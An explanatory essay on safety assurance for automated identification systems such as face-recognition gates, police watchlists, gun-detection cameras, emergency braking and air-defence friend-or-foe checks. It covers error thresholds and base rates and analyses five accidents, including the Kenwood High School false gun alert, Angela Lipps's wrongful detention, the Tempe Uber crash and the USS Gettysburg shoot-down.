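# Safety assurance for automated identification systems that act on people in physical space

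## What these systems do and what safety assurance means

An automated identification system uses readings from a camera, radar or other sensor to work out who a person is, what class of object is present, or whether someone belongs to a group that the operator is looking for or wants to protect. Many systems only keep a record. Others trigger a physical response, so that a gate stays locked, a police officer stops a passer-by, a car brakes or an air-defence crew launches a missile. A wrong result can then leave someone hurt, detained or dead. Safety assurance means establishing with evidence that such harm is unlikely enough for a stated use in stated conditions.

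The word "identification" has narrower meanings elsewhere. In biometrics, the automated recognition of people by traits such as the face, fingers or iris, it means searching a database for an unknown person (Pato and Millett, 2010, *Biometric Recognition*, a study for the US National Research Council). *A Risk Assessment Framework for Digital Identification Systems* (Woodruff, Drewry and colleagues, 2025) uses it mostly for digital credentials, and its 37 cases include iris scans that refugees use to collect food. The wider sense is more useful for safety, because a gun detector that stores no names can still lead to a particular person being handcuffed.

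### Four tasks

The simplest task is to verify a claimed identity. An employee holds a card to a reader at the office door and puts a finger on a sensor. The system fetches the one fingerprint record linked to the card, compares it with the scanned print, and unlocks the door if they match.

In a watchlist search, a camera at a border crossing or on a shopping street compares each face with stored images of people the police want to find, without anyone claiming an identity. If the system reports a match, an officer goes to stop the person. Most passers-by are not on the list, so the correct result for nearly all of them is no match. The system compares each face with every entry, so, as Pato and Millett point out, a longer list gives a person who is not on it more chances to resemble someone who is.

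A system can detect a class of object or person without stored records of individuals. A car with automatic emergency braking, for example, brakes when it detects a vehicle or pedestrian in its path. Class detection is also used by sensors that stop an industrial robot when a worker steps too close, and by camera software that detects guns in a school corridor.

Air-defence crews routinely identify aircraft as friend or foe by sending a coded radio signal to an approaching aircraft, and they decide whether to fire partly on the basis of the reply. A correct reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is an enemy, because a friendly aircraft's transponder, the device that replies, may be broken. Soldiers have also used biometric tools to classify individuals as friend or foe, which Pato and Millett mention in connection with campaigns against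 insurgents.

### The action chain at a gate

A gate that opens when it recognizes a face shows the whole action chain, from the sensor reading to the physical action and the correction of mistakes. The sequence follows Pato and Millett's general scheme and the advice for sensitive sites in *Biometric Authentication in Automatic Access Control Systems*, published by Britain's National Protective Security Authority.

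1. Enrolment comes first. A supervisor photographs each authorised person, and software reduces the photograph to a template, a compact record of the features of the face. An old or badly lit photograph causes trouble at every later visit.
2. The person arrives, presents a card, and a camera takes a new picture. Face recognition works quite accurately, according to NPSA, with a full frontal view, good lighting and more than 100 pixels between the centres of the eyes. Sometimes the camera gets no usable picture at all.
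3. Software extracts the features of the new picture, compares them with the template that belongs to the card, and computes a score for how alike they are.
4. If the score lies above a set value, the threshold, the system reports a match. A separate test checks that a live face, and not a photograph or a mask, is in front of the camera.
5. The gate opens or stays shut.
6. After a refusal the person tries again, or a guard compares card and face and opens the gate by hand.
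7. Staff log the failure and take a new enrolment photograph of anyone whom the gate keeps refusing.

The timing of the human check depends on how the system is used. At the gate, the check comes after the system has acted. In a watchlist search, an officer can look at the alert before stopping anyone. When a car has to brake within a fraction of a second, there is no time for a human check.

These systems can also fail when the matcher works correctly. An intruder can slip in behind an employee, or the face can match the right record but the record is wrong because nobody withdrew the access of someone who left last month. Pato and Millett warn that greater confidence in the match does not bring a corresponding increase in confidence in the data attached to it.

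The number of attempts a system allows affects how often it makes errors. According to NPSA, biometric systems typically fail to recognise an enrolled person in 1–5% of attempts. At 5%, a gate that allows a single attempt refuses an employee once in 20 visits. With three attempts, the figure would drop to one in 8,000 (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05) if the attempts were independent. Often they aren't. A bricklayer with worn fingertips, for example, is likely to fail at a fingerprint reader all three times. Allowing three attempts also gives an impostor three chances to be accepted.

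### Thresholds and the two errors

Pictures of the same face vary with light, angle, expression and age, so the right person scores high but rarely perfectly, and a stranger scores low but rarely zero. The system measures similarity, and identity is inferred from it. On a chart, the scores form two overlapping humps, one for comparisons of people with their own templates and another, at lower scores, for comparisons with strangers. The threshold lies within the overlap.

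Two errors follow. In a false positive the system reports a match or an object that is not there; in a false negative it misses one that is. Biometrics engineers speak of false matches and false non-matches. For a threshold $t$ their rates are

$$\text{FMR}(t) = P(\text{score} \ge t \mid \text{different people}), \qquad \text{FNMR}(t) = P(\text{score} < t \mid \text{same person}).$$

Raising the threshold $t$ makes the gate accept fewer strangers but refuse more of the right people. In an invented example, right-person scores average 80 and strangers' scores average 40, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. With the threshold at 60, the gate refuses 2.3% of the right people and accepts 2.3% of strangers. At 70, it accepts only about 0.1% of strangers but refuses 16% of the right people. At 50, it accepts 16% of strangers and refuses only about 0.1% of the right people.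 Changing the threshold cannot reduce both errors at once. Reducing both requires more separation between the two sets of scores, through better light, a better camera, more recent enrolment photographs or better software.

Where to set the threshold depends on what each error costs. Let $p$ be the probability, given the score, that this is the right person. Opening the gate then has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$ and refusing has an expected cost of $p\,C_{FN}$, where the two $C$s stand for the harm of a false positive and a false negative. Opening is the better choice when

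$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}.$$

If letting in a stranger is 99 times as bad as refusing an employee, the gate should open only when $p$, the probability that the person is an employee, exceeds 99%. Setting this threshold requires someone to put a number on the harm. The probability $p$ depends on the score and on the base rate, which is the share of people examined who really are what the system looks for.

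### Which error hurts people, and where a system can retreat

| Use | False positive | False negative |
|---|---|---|
| Robot that stops for people | The robot stops for nobody | The robot keeps moving and can strike a worker |
| Automatic emergency braking | The car brakes hard on a clear road, and the car behind may hit it | The car hits what is in front of it |
| Gun detection on cameras | Armed police may confront an unarmed person | A gun goes unnoticed |
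| Police watchlist | An officer stops the wrong person | A wanted person walks on |
| Face-controlled gate | A stranger gets through | An entitled person cannot get through |
| Air defence, looking for enemies | The crew fires on a friendly or civilian aircraft | An attacker gets through |

For the robot, the dangerous error is missing a person. In gun detection, both errors are dangerous. A false alert puts the person reported in danger they would not otherwise face, as it did in 2025 for a pupil at Kenwood High School in Maryland. A missed gun leaves everyone roughly as safe as they would have been without the detector, unless the school has relaxed its other precautions because it has one.

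At a security gate, either admitting the wrong person or refusing the right one may be the worse error. Admitting a stranger is serious at a nuclear plant but usually not at a gym, and a refusal that is normally just annoying could trap someone during a fire. A false match can also have opposite effects in different systems. Pato and Millett contrast a door, where a false match lets the wrong person in, with a system that searches for duplicate registrations, where a false match denies access to someone entitled to it.

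Stopping the robot is a good response to doubt because a stopped robot rarely harms anyone. Engineers call such a condition a safe state. A handbook preface from VDE Verlag, a German technical publisher, describes the usual approach, in which the system either performs its safety task despite an internal failure or goes to a safe state that its designers chose beforehand. For cars, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) uses the more modest term "minimal risk condition" for a state that reduces risk when the vehicle cannot complete its trip. This term seems right for cars because one that has stopped on a motorway still obstructs traffic.

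Recognition software can use a "reject option", which Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) describe in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*. When the software's confidence is low, it gives no answer and a person examines the case. They point out that human review takes time, so only an automatic stop will work where events unfold in milliseconds. They also note that the confidence figure can be misleading for inputs unlike the training data, where human review would help most.

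An air-defence crew has no safe state, because firing can kill the people aboard a friendly aircraft and holding fire can kill the crew and the people they are defending. Switching the equipment off amounts to holding fire.

### Hazard, risk and safety function

A hazard is a system state that can lead to harm, such as a robot arm moving while a worker is within reach. Risk combines the probability of that harm with its severity. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which writes standards for electrical equipment, defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of injury or damage to health (IEC, 2004). In its later wording, tolerable risk depends on the current values of society (IEC, 2022). A safe system can therefore still hurt someone, and engineering alone cannot settle how much risk is acceptable.

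Varshney and Alemzadeh think that reducing risk in this sense is not enough to make software that learns from examples safe, because calculating a risk requires knowing the probabilities. If nobody has tested a face matcher on people in dust masks, its error rate for them is unknown and may be high. They define safety as reducing both risk and this kind of uncertainty wherever the possible outcome is severe enough to count as harm.

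A safety function brings about or maintains a safe state. The IEC gives the example of a rotating blade under a hinged cover. When someone lifts the cover by 5 mm or more, a switch cuts power to the motor and applies a brake, and the blade stops within one second. How dependably the function must work is a separate requirement, which the IEC's general standard, IEC 61508, grades in four safety integrity levels. This requirement applies to everything the function needs, from the sensor through the control logic to the final actuator, including any critical action by a human operator. By that reasoning, if a person has to confirm an alert before a machine acts, the requirement covers that person's performance as well as the camera's.

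Some of the inherited vocabulary fits recognition badly. IEC 61508's category of "safe failure", as worded in Schneider Electric's *Functional Safety Terminology*, includes failures that trigger the safety function spuriously. That is sensible for a blade or a robot. But if a school treated its gun alert as a safety function and used the same definition, it would classify a false alert as a safe failure even with armed police on the way.

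### Wrong with nothing broken

Functional safety limits harm from faults in electrical, electronic and programmable systems, such as a cracked sensor, a software bug or a lost power supply. A recogniser can be wrong without any such fault. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) covers cases where a system has no fault but its specification or abilities fall short of the situation. One of its examples is an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a highway. ISO calls the circumstance that sets off the mistake a triggering condition. The mistake causes injury only if other conditions are also present, such as a car close behind whose driver cannot react in time.

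Low evening sun could do the same at the gate. The score could fall below the threshold even though the camera works and the software runs as written, and a technician would find nothing to repair.

An engineer can guard against a failing component by fitting a second one and comparing the two, but a second copy of a recogniser will probably misread the same signs as the first. Developers instead have to change the sensor or the software, restrict the conditions in which the function operates, hand control to a person, or search for situations that nobody has thought of yet.

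Faults and the shortcomings of fault-free systems overlap somewhat. The IEC lists incorrect specifications among the causes of dangerous failure, and cites a study of 34 control-system incidents that found specification to be the primary cause in 44% of them. ISO grants that one could class these shortcomings as systematic faults, but holds that they need measures of their own. Its standard covers only road vehicles, but the distinction is useful well beyond them, because systems such as face matchers and gun detectors ordinarily make errors without any fault.

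### Security, privacy and fairness

Security deals with deliberate attacks on a system. Safety standards tend to leave it out. ISO excludes cybersecurity threats from its standard, and IEC 61508 does not cover precautions against unauthorised people interfering with a safety system. Safety and security are hard to separate in an identification system, because the same gate can wrongly open for an impostor in a convincing mask or an honest stranger with a similar face. NPSA adds that attackers will use the fallback procedure if it is weaker than the biometric check, so the guard's manual override needs as much care as the camera.

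Privacy concerns who holds information about a person and what they do with it. A face search can be accurate and injure no one but still be an intrusion. Privacy and safety overlap when the data is misused. Woodruff and colleagues give the example of the refugee iris scans, which create a database of identifiers that a vulnerable group can never change. Refugee advocates see the database as a threat to personal safety.

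Fairness concerns how errors fall on different groups. NPSA warns that a face system whose training data do not represent its users will make more errors for part of the population. Once errors lead to police stops or injuries, those people carry more of the risk. Varshney and Alemzadeh suggest limiting this disparity in the design, for example by requiring that the expected harm to a protected group be at most 5/4 of the harm to everyone else. Such a limit constrains only the ratio, so a system that endangers everyone equally would still meet it.

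### Assurance, certification and evidence

Assurance gives people grounds for confidence that a system is safe enough, and an assurance case sets out those grounds as a structured argument. Certification is narrower. A certifying body, usually independent, attests that a product or process meets a named set of requirements, so the certificate's value depends on what those requirements cover. For example, NPSA keeps a catalogue of independently tested biometric systems and advises critical sites to use only these, but its tests of the biometric function concentrate on accuracy and resistance to attack. Each site is responsible for how its guards treat people whom the system wrongly refuses.

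Different kinds of evidence establish different things about a system. Accident reports show how a wrong result led to harm on a particular occasion. Calculation gives the number of wrong actions to expect from known error rates and a known flow of people. Laboratory tests measure the recogniser's accuracy on a chosen set of data. Service records show what happened when people encountered the system in real conditions, and Pato and Millett found that laboratory results often fail to predict this. Experiments on human checkers test whether a person who sees a wrong result will catch it. Engineering analysis identifies which failures and shortcomings could lead to harm, and what the design must do about them. An assurance case combines all of this evidence to establish whether the system is acceptable for one use. A certificate shows only that someone checked the system against a particular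 list.

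## Accident reports: five wrong identifications and what followed

The value of an accident report depends heavily on who compiled it. For the death in Tempe, Arizona, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had the car's data and could reconstruct the crash down to tenths of a second. The account of the robot in South Korea is based on what police told reporters in the first days. Much of the story of Angela Lipps comes from her lawsuit, on which no court has ruled. The cases also differ in how much the identification was to blame, and the popular account of the robot's error may well be wrong.

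### Kenwood High School: police came after the cancellation

On 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, aged 16, was sitting with three friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, waiting for a ride home after football practice. He had been eating Doritos. The school district uses Omnilert, software that scans images from the district's existing cameras for guns, and it flagged him as possibly holding one.

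People still disagree about what the software reacted to. A company spokesman, quoted in The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*, blamed the lighting, the colouring of the bag and the way Allen held it, and said that the image still looks like a gun to most people who know that it isn't. When police showed Allen the image, he thought it looked like a bag of chips. Maryland's Inspector General for Education later concluded, The Baltimore Banner reported, that the software had responded to the position, angle and movement of his hand, which held an unidentified item near his pocket.

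Omnilert's monitoring team checked the picture, thought it showed a gun, and forwarded it. The district's safety staff then checked it and saw that there was no gun. Most of the times below come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025); the dispatch time comes from the students' lawsuit, as reported in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*.

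| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police liaison review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:21 | Police dispatch officers (alleged) |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

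CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* places the cancellation after the search, but the district's timeline and the students' complaint place it well before.

According to the complaint, officers, many with guns drawn, ordered all four boys to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. The complaint also says that one officer thanked them for not running away, because "that would have been a real problem" (quoted in Simpson, 2026, *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*). If the officer meant this literally, the outcome depended partly on four frightened teenagers not running.

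The human check had therefore worked within two minutes, but police still came. The inspector general found that the alert had gone to 15 people, five in the school system and ten in the police department. Only the safety staff were supposed to validate or cancel it, and everyone else received it "for awareness purposes", in the district's words. But a principal who receives a picture of someone apparently holding a gun at her school is likely to act on it.

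The principal opened the alert from a text message on her phone, followed a link to the video and enlarged the image. The investigators noted that zooming in on the student's hand could make a user overlook the text announcing the cancellation. She told them she noticed the cancellation only after she had tried to reach safety staff and had spoken to police, who by then had cleared the grounds. In WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, the students' lawyer says that she overrode the cancellation. Overriding a decision normally means knowing about it, so the lawyer's account would point to a problem of authority rather than the problem of communication that the principal's account suggests.

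The procedure was apparently unclear to others as well. The district's spokeswoman first said that the principal had followed protocol by alerting the resource officer, then clarified days later that administrators are expected to deal directly with the central security office. If she could be unsure of the procedure in the week of the incident, the principal could easily have been unsure of it that night.

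The message also became more definite as people passed it on, and lost the doubt that had justified a human review. Omnilert had sent an image for review, with a 90% confidence rating according to the complaint. The principal allegedly sent a screenshot of it to the resource officer, and the patrol officers arrived on a call for a suspicious person with a weapon. The students allege that the responding officers had the picture and did not look at it before drawing their guns. They also say that the cancellation notice went to everyone who had received the original alert, which would include the ten police recipients, and none of them stopped the dispatch. WMAR-2 News reported the inspector general's warning that the district loses control of alert notifications once police are involved.

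Investigators heard that administrators had received in-person training before the system went live, but could not verify this because the district supplied no attendance logs. They found that the district had held only a few meetings about alerts and had trained nobody individually. They recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, that staff use the Omnilert app instead of text messages so that everyone sees the same thing, and that school executives and police train twice a year. The district accepted the recommendations and said it had retrained administrators and police in November. These measures make a missed cancellation less likely, but none would by itself stop a dispatch that somebody has already started by telephone.

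#### Did it work as intended?

Omnilert told CBS News that the system "operated as designed" by detecting a possible threat, sending it to people for review, and having no further involvement once the event was resolved. The superintendent, Myriam Rogers, said much the same in WMAR-2 News' *'I don't think a chip bag should be mistaken for a gun'*. In its answer to the lawsuit a year later, the company said that the software sends anything that could be a firearm to trained people because missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome, and that a canceled alert "must stay canceled".

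This defence is probably fair as a description of the software, but the accident arose from how the software was connected to the people around it. A low threshold followed by human review is a coherent design, and the reviewers caught the error. But the design is safe only if the reviewers can stop the action, and at Kenwood they couldn't. According to the complaint, the district had configured the system to notify administrators and police as soon as Omnilert's own team approved an alert, before the district's reviewers had decided anything. A false alarm that two officials would have dismissed can do far more harm when a third person can send armed police on the basis of the same picture.

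The inspector general also found no racial bias, on the grounds that the software does not use race or gender and analyzes only a moving object. Allen is Black, and his grandfather, Lamont Davis, remains unconvinced. The inspector general's reason does not fully answer him, because software that does not use race can still make more errors for one group. For example, dark skin and a dark object may be harder to tell apart in poor light. Checking for such a difference would require measuring error rates by group. Davis also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students, which no test of the software could answer.

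The four students sued on 17 November 2026 in Baltimore County Circuit Court. The defendants include Omnilert, the school board, the principal and police officers. The claims include unreasonable search, false arrest and negligence. The students want damages and an order barring the district from using Omnilert until its training and protocols improve. The court has not decided whether the allegations are true.

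### Angela Lipps: 163 days in custody

In April and May 2025, a woman used stolen identities and fake identity cards to take money from banks in Fargo and West Fargo, North Dakota. Police had surveillance footage of her and the photograph on a fake card. Somebody submitted a photograph to Clearview AI, whose software searches a very large collection of face images, and the search returned Angela Lipps, a grandmother about 1,200 miles away in Tennessee.

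The photograph from the fake card was searched, but the surveillance pictures were not. Dave Zibolski, then Fargo's police chief, said in March 2026 that his detectives had "assumed wrongly" that both had been submitted, according to FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother sues Fargo after being held in jail for 6 months*. He pointed out that the face on a fake card may not belong to the person using it. A perfect face matcher could not have fixed this, because if the photograph on the card had really been of Lipps, a correct match would still have led police to the wrong woman. The detectives treated an identification of the person in the photograph as an identification of the thief.

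West Fargo's police, who held the Clearview licence, had the same lead. Lipps says in her lawsuit that they declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated it, and that one of their captains called face recognition "close to a last-ditch effort". These details come from Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*, a second-hand account that draws on Fox News. However, FOX 9 also reports that a West Fargo investigator declined to act. The two neighbouring departments responded to the same search result in opposite ways, which suggests that the decisive difference was how each treated a lead.

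The rest of her case against the detective, Lucas Heck, consists of allegations. Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* quotes the complaint at length. Lipps says she had never been to North Dakota, she did not look like the woman in the footage and no bank witness identified her. She alleges that Heck obtained the warrant without independent evidence, although West Fargo and state policies forbid officers to rely on face recognition alone and vendors print warnings against it. According to the second-hand account, she also says he presented the match as a positive identification and ignored her neck tattoo, which the suspect did not have.

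Armed officers arrested her on 14 July 2025 while she was looking after a neighbour's children. She says she spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail as a fugitive, without bail, and that nobody interviewed her. North Dakota then held her on eight felony charges. Her bank records showed she had been in Tennessee at the time of the thefts, and prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 December, 163 days after the arrest. She says that by then she had lost her home, her car and her belongings.

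At Kenwood, the correction came in two minutes but did not reach the right people. In Lipps's case there was plenty of time to correct the error, and the evidence that cleared her had existed since before her arrest. Legal procedure added to the delay because, once a warrant existed, the Tennessee jail was holding her as a fugitive, and its job was to hand her over, not to re-examine a photograph. Fargo's police have acknowledged errors in the investigation. Lipps filed suit in federal court in September 2026. ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) reported that she is asking for $10 million. The city declined to comment on the suit.

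#### Why a photo line-up may not help

Police can check a match by asking a witness to pick the culprit from a set of photographs, but the witness's choice may not be independent evidence. Robert Dillon, a Florida man whom police arrested after a face search and a photo line-up, disputes in his lawsuit that it is. The software selected him because he resembled the culprit, so a witness who then picks the photograph that most resembles the culprit is largely repeating the software's selection.

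The argument can be put in terms of odds. A witness's choice multiplies the odds that the suspect is guilty by

$$\frac{P(\text{witness picks suspect} \mid \text{suspect is the culprit})}{P(\text{witness picks suspect} \mid \text{suspect is innocent})}.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a witness picks the real culprit 60% of the time, and picks an innocent suspect 10% of the time if the police found him through something like a car registration. The witness is then six times as likely to pick the culprit as the innocent suspect, so a pick is useful evidence. But if the innocent suspect is the closest lookalike in a database of millions, and the witness picks him 50% of the time, the culprit is only 1.2 times as likely to be picked, and the line-up adds almost nothing. The other photographs don't help much, because police normally choose them to fit a verbal description, and many people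 who fit "white man, fifties, grey beard" look nothing like each other.

The size of the effect depends on the witness. Someone who saw the culprit at close range for several minutes may reject a lookalike whom the software accepted. But jurors, and perhaps detectives, are likely to give an identification full weight however well the witness saw the culprit. Detroit's police accepted a version of the argument in 2024, when they settled a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom they had arrested after a false match. They agreed not to hold a photo line-up based on a face-search lead without independent evidence linking the person to the crime.

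### The robot in South Korea: perhaps no mistaken identity at all

In November 2023 an industrial robot killed a man in his forties at a vegetable-packing plant in Goseong, South Korea. He worked for a company that installs such robots and had come to check this one. The robot's arm, which lifts boxes onto pallets, grabbed him and pressed him against the machinery, crushing his face and chest. Police confirmed the death and these general circumstances.

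It is less certain that the robot failed to tell the man from a box of vegetables, as the South Korean news agency Yonhap reported and many outlets repeated. A police official who spoke anonymously to the Associated Press rejected this claim. He said that the robot's sensors were designed to recognise boxes, that camera footage showed the man approaching with a box in his hands, and that the box probably triggered the movement. Another officer described the robot as a simple machine without advanced artificial intelligence. Both spoke within days of the death, before police had established whether the machine was defective or someone had made a mistake.

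The two versions suggest different ways to prevent such a death. If the robot mistook the man for a box, a better recogniser might have saved him. If it correctly detected a box he was holding, he died because the machine had no means of detecting people. The remedy then is a separate safety function that stops the arm when anyone is within reach, or a procedure that cuts the power before anyone goes in. These protections would also help under the first version, so a plant owner need not wait for the dispute to be settled before adopting them.

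Maintenance in general poses a further difficulty. Someone checking a robot's sensors may need it to be powered, and may have to stand where production workers never go. Safeguards that assume an empty work area are weakest during these checks.

### Tempe: 5.6 seconds of detection and no emergency braking

On the night of 18 March 2018 Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk, when a Volvo that Uber was using to test automated driving struck and killed her. According to the NTSB's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car was travelling at about 44 mph. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was more than 100 metres away, and continued to detect her, but the software kept changing how it classified her.

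| Seconds before impact | Classification | What the software predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No predicted path yet |
| 5.2 | Other object | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between not moving and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
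| 1.5 | Other object | Not moving, partly in the way; the car plans to steer around |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Moving into the car's path; the car holds back its response |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The car begins to slow and sounds an alert |

The changing labels mattered more because the software discarded the object's past positions each time the label changed. It needed several positions in a row under one label to predict a path, so each new label made it start again. Although a person had been walking steadily across the road for several seconds, the software repeatedly treated her as something that had just appeared. When it briefly settled on "vehicle" or "bicycle", it treated her as travelling along the lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

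The software did not recognise an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact, and it then waited one second before acting. Uber's engineers had added this delay, which they called action suppression, to keep the car from braking violently in response to the software's many false alarms. During the delay, the system was to verify the hazard or the human operator was to take over. If a collision was still avoidable afterwards, the car would brake hard. If it wasn't, the car would sound an alert and slow down gradually, as the design did not include hard braking just to soften an impact. By a rough calculation, braking at the system's own limit of 7 m/s² as soon as it recognised the emergency would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 20 mph, which a pedestrian is much more likely to survive.

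Uber suppressed false alarms even though this delayed reactions, and relied on a person to cover the misses. Omnilert made the opposite choice, accepting many false alarms in order to miss few guns and relying on people to filter them out.

In Tempe the operator was not watching the road. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about one second before the impact. She took hold of the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg and braked only afterward. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It found that Uber had contributed by assessing risks inadequately, supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about their tendency to grow complacent, and it traced these failures to a poor safety culture. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one some months before the crash, and managers rarely reviewed footage from the in-car camera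 that recorded operators. The NTSB also listed Herzberg's impairment and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors.

The car also had Volvo's own emergency braking, which could have acted without the operator, but Uber disabled it whenever the test system was driving. Volvo later simulated the crash in 20 variations, and its braking avoided the collision in 17. Volvo made the braking system, so its simulation is not neutral evidence, but even a much lower success rate would have been better than none. After the crash, Uber removed the one-second delay and changed the software so that an object kept its history when its label changed.

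### USS Gettysburg and the aircraft over Kuwait

On 22 December 2024 the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired missiles at two American fighters over the Red Sea. The fighters belonged to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman, which the cruiser was there to protect. One missile destroyed an F/A-18, whose two crew members ejected and survived. The other narrowly missed the second aircraft. The ship's crew had mistaken the approaching jets for anti-ship cruise missiles. They had some reason to expect missiles, since the Houthi movement in Yemen had been attacking ships in the area with drones and missiles, including that night.

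The captain could have held fire, or someone in the ship's combat information centre could have persuaded him that the aircraft were friendly. The Navy's investigation, released in December 2025, faulted his decision given all the information available. It also described conditions that made the mistake easier to make: degraded identification equipment, too little joint training between the cruiser and the rest of the carrier's group, and fatigue.

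An aircraft's failure to reply to an identification signal is weak evidence that it is hostile, even when the ship's equipment works. If the equipment doesn't reliably send the signal or display the reply, the apparent silence is hardly evidence at all, because friendly and hostile aircraft look the same. A crew that knows this can discount the silence and look for other signs, such as whether the carrier is expecting aircraft back. That takes practice with the carrier's routines and some alertness, which poor joint training and fatigue reduce. Unreliable equipment, poor joint training and fatigue therefore compound each other, and treating them as independent failures would understate the danger.

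A cruise missile that close leaves a crew only seconds to decide, and waiting could have led to the loss of the ship. That makes the crew's error more understandable. It also means that most of the useful work has to happen earlier, in repairing the equipment, rehearsing with the carrier and deciding who may object.

A larger loss followed in March 2026, when Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait during Iranian attacks with aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected and survived. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, called it an apparent friendly-fire incident, said that Kuwait had acknowledged it, and said the cause was under investigation. The announcement does not establish whether a transponder, a data link, a procedure or a person failed. Because three aircraft were shot down in one episode, whatever made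 the first look hostile probably applied to the others, and no correction arrived in time to save them.

### What recurs

| Case | Wrong conclusion | Who or what could have stopped it | Physical result | Basis of the account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenwood | A student is holding a gun | Safety staff, who did cancel; the principal; police dispatch | Armed detention of four students | Inspector general, district timeline, untested lawsuit |
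| Lipps | The face on a fake card is the thief's | The detective; anyone who checked her bank records | 163 days in custody | Police statements, untested lawsuit |
| South Korea | Disputed: a man is a box, or none | A device that stops the arm for people; cutting the power | A worker's death | Early police statements in the press |
| Tempe | A pedestrian is a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object | The operator; Volvo's disabled brakes | A pedestrian's death | Full NTSB investigation |
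| Gettysburg | Friendly jets are cruise missiles | The captain and his watch team | One aircraft destroyed, another nearly hit | Navy investigation |

In at least two of these cases, someone made the correct judgement, but it did not stop the action. Kenwood's safety staff cancelled the alert, and West Fargo's police declined to act on the match, but in each case another person could still go ahead on the original result. A cancellation therefore has to block the next step, or at least reach whoever is about to take it.

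Several of the errors also gained credibility as they were passed along. At Kenwood, the company's reviewer, the principal and the resource officer all worked from one image, but patrol officers who heard of a person with a weapon could reasonably have thought that somebody had seen a gun. Lipps went from a possible match to the subject of a warrant and then to a fugitive without bail, though no new evidence against her is known to have emerged in between. The Dillon argument describes the same process, but involving a witness. The software in Tempe made the reverse mistake. It had several seconds of consistent evidence that something was crossing the road, but discarded that evidence each time it changed the object's label.

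Lack of time explains only some of the harm. The Gettysburg's crew had seconds, and Uber's software spent most of the last second before the collision waiting. But police reached Kenwood 17 minutes after the cancellation, and Lipps's jailers had more than five months. Extra time helps only if someone has the job of rechecking the identification and the authority to let the person go.

These five cases don't show how often such errors happen. They became known because someone died, an aircraft fell into the sea or a family spoke to reporters. If police stop someone for ten minutes and release them with an apology, there may be no record of it. Accident reports also omit the times a reviewer cancelled a false alert or a car braked in time. Calculating a rate requires both the number of harmful errors and the number of people scanned, alerts raised or miles driven, and investigating one accident,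 however thoroughly, adds only one case to the count of errors.

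## Calculations: how small error rates become frequent wrong actions

Suppose police compare passers-by on a shopping street with a watchlist of 1,000 people, and the software wrongly matches a stranger to an entry once in every million comparisons. On an average day, 50,000 people walk past. One of them is on the list, and the software detects 90% of the listed people who pass. Checking 50,000 faces against 1,000 entries takes 50 million comparisons a day, so the police should expect about 50 false alerts a day and 0.9 correct ones.

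### The share of alerts that are correct

An officer who receives an alert wants to know how likely it is to be right. Let $r$ be the base rate, $d$ the probability that the software detects a listed person, and $a$ the probability that someone who is not on the list sets off an alert. Of everyone who walks past, a share $rd$ are on the list and set off an alert, and a share $(1-r)a$ are not on it and set one off anyway. So

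$$P(\text{listed} \mid \text{alert}) = \frac{rd}{rd + (1-r)a}.$$

On the imagined street, $r$ is 1 in 50,000, $d$ is 0.9, and $a$ is about 1 in 1,000, because each face has 1,000 chances of a one-in-a-million error. Only 1.8% of the alerts are correct. That share would be much higher if the software were better at telling strangers apart.

| Wrong matches per comparison | False alerts a day | Correct alerts a day | Share of alerts that are correct |
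|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 50 | 0.9 | 1.8% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.5 | 0.9 | 64% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.05 | 0.9 | 95% |

Even perfect detection would raise the share of alerts that are correct only from 1.8% to 2%, because nearly all the alerts come from the 49,999 people who are not on the list. The base rate matters much more. If 100 of the 50,000 passers-by were on the list, nearly two-thirds of the alerts would be correct with the same software.

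A single accuracy figure does not show how many of the people a system flags are innocent. The essay *Facial recognition* (2026) estimates that British adults make about 20 billion shop visits a year and that shoplifting occurs on about one visit in 10,000. At that rate, software that never flagged anyone would be right 99.99% of the time. If the software did flag people, and was 99.99% accurate for both shoplifters and everyone else, it would still flag one innocent person for every shoplifter.

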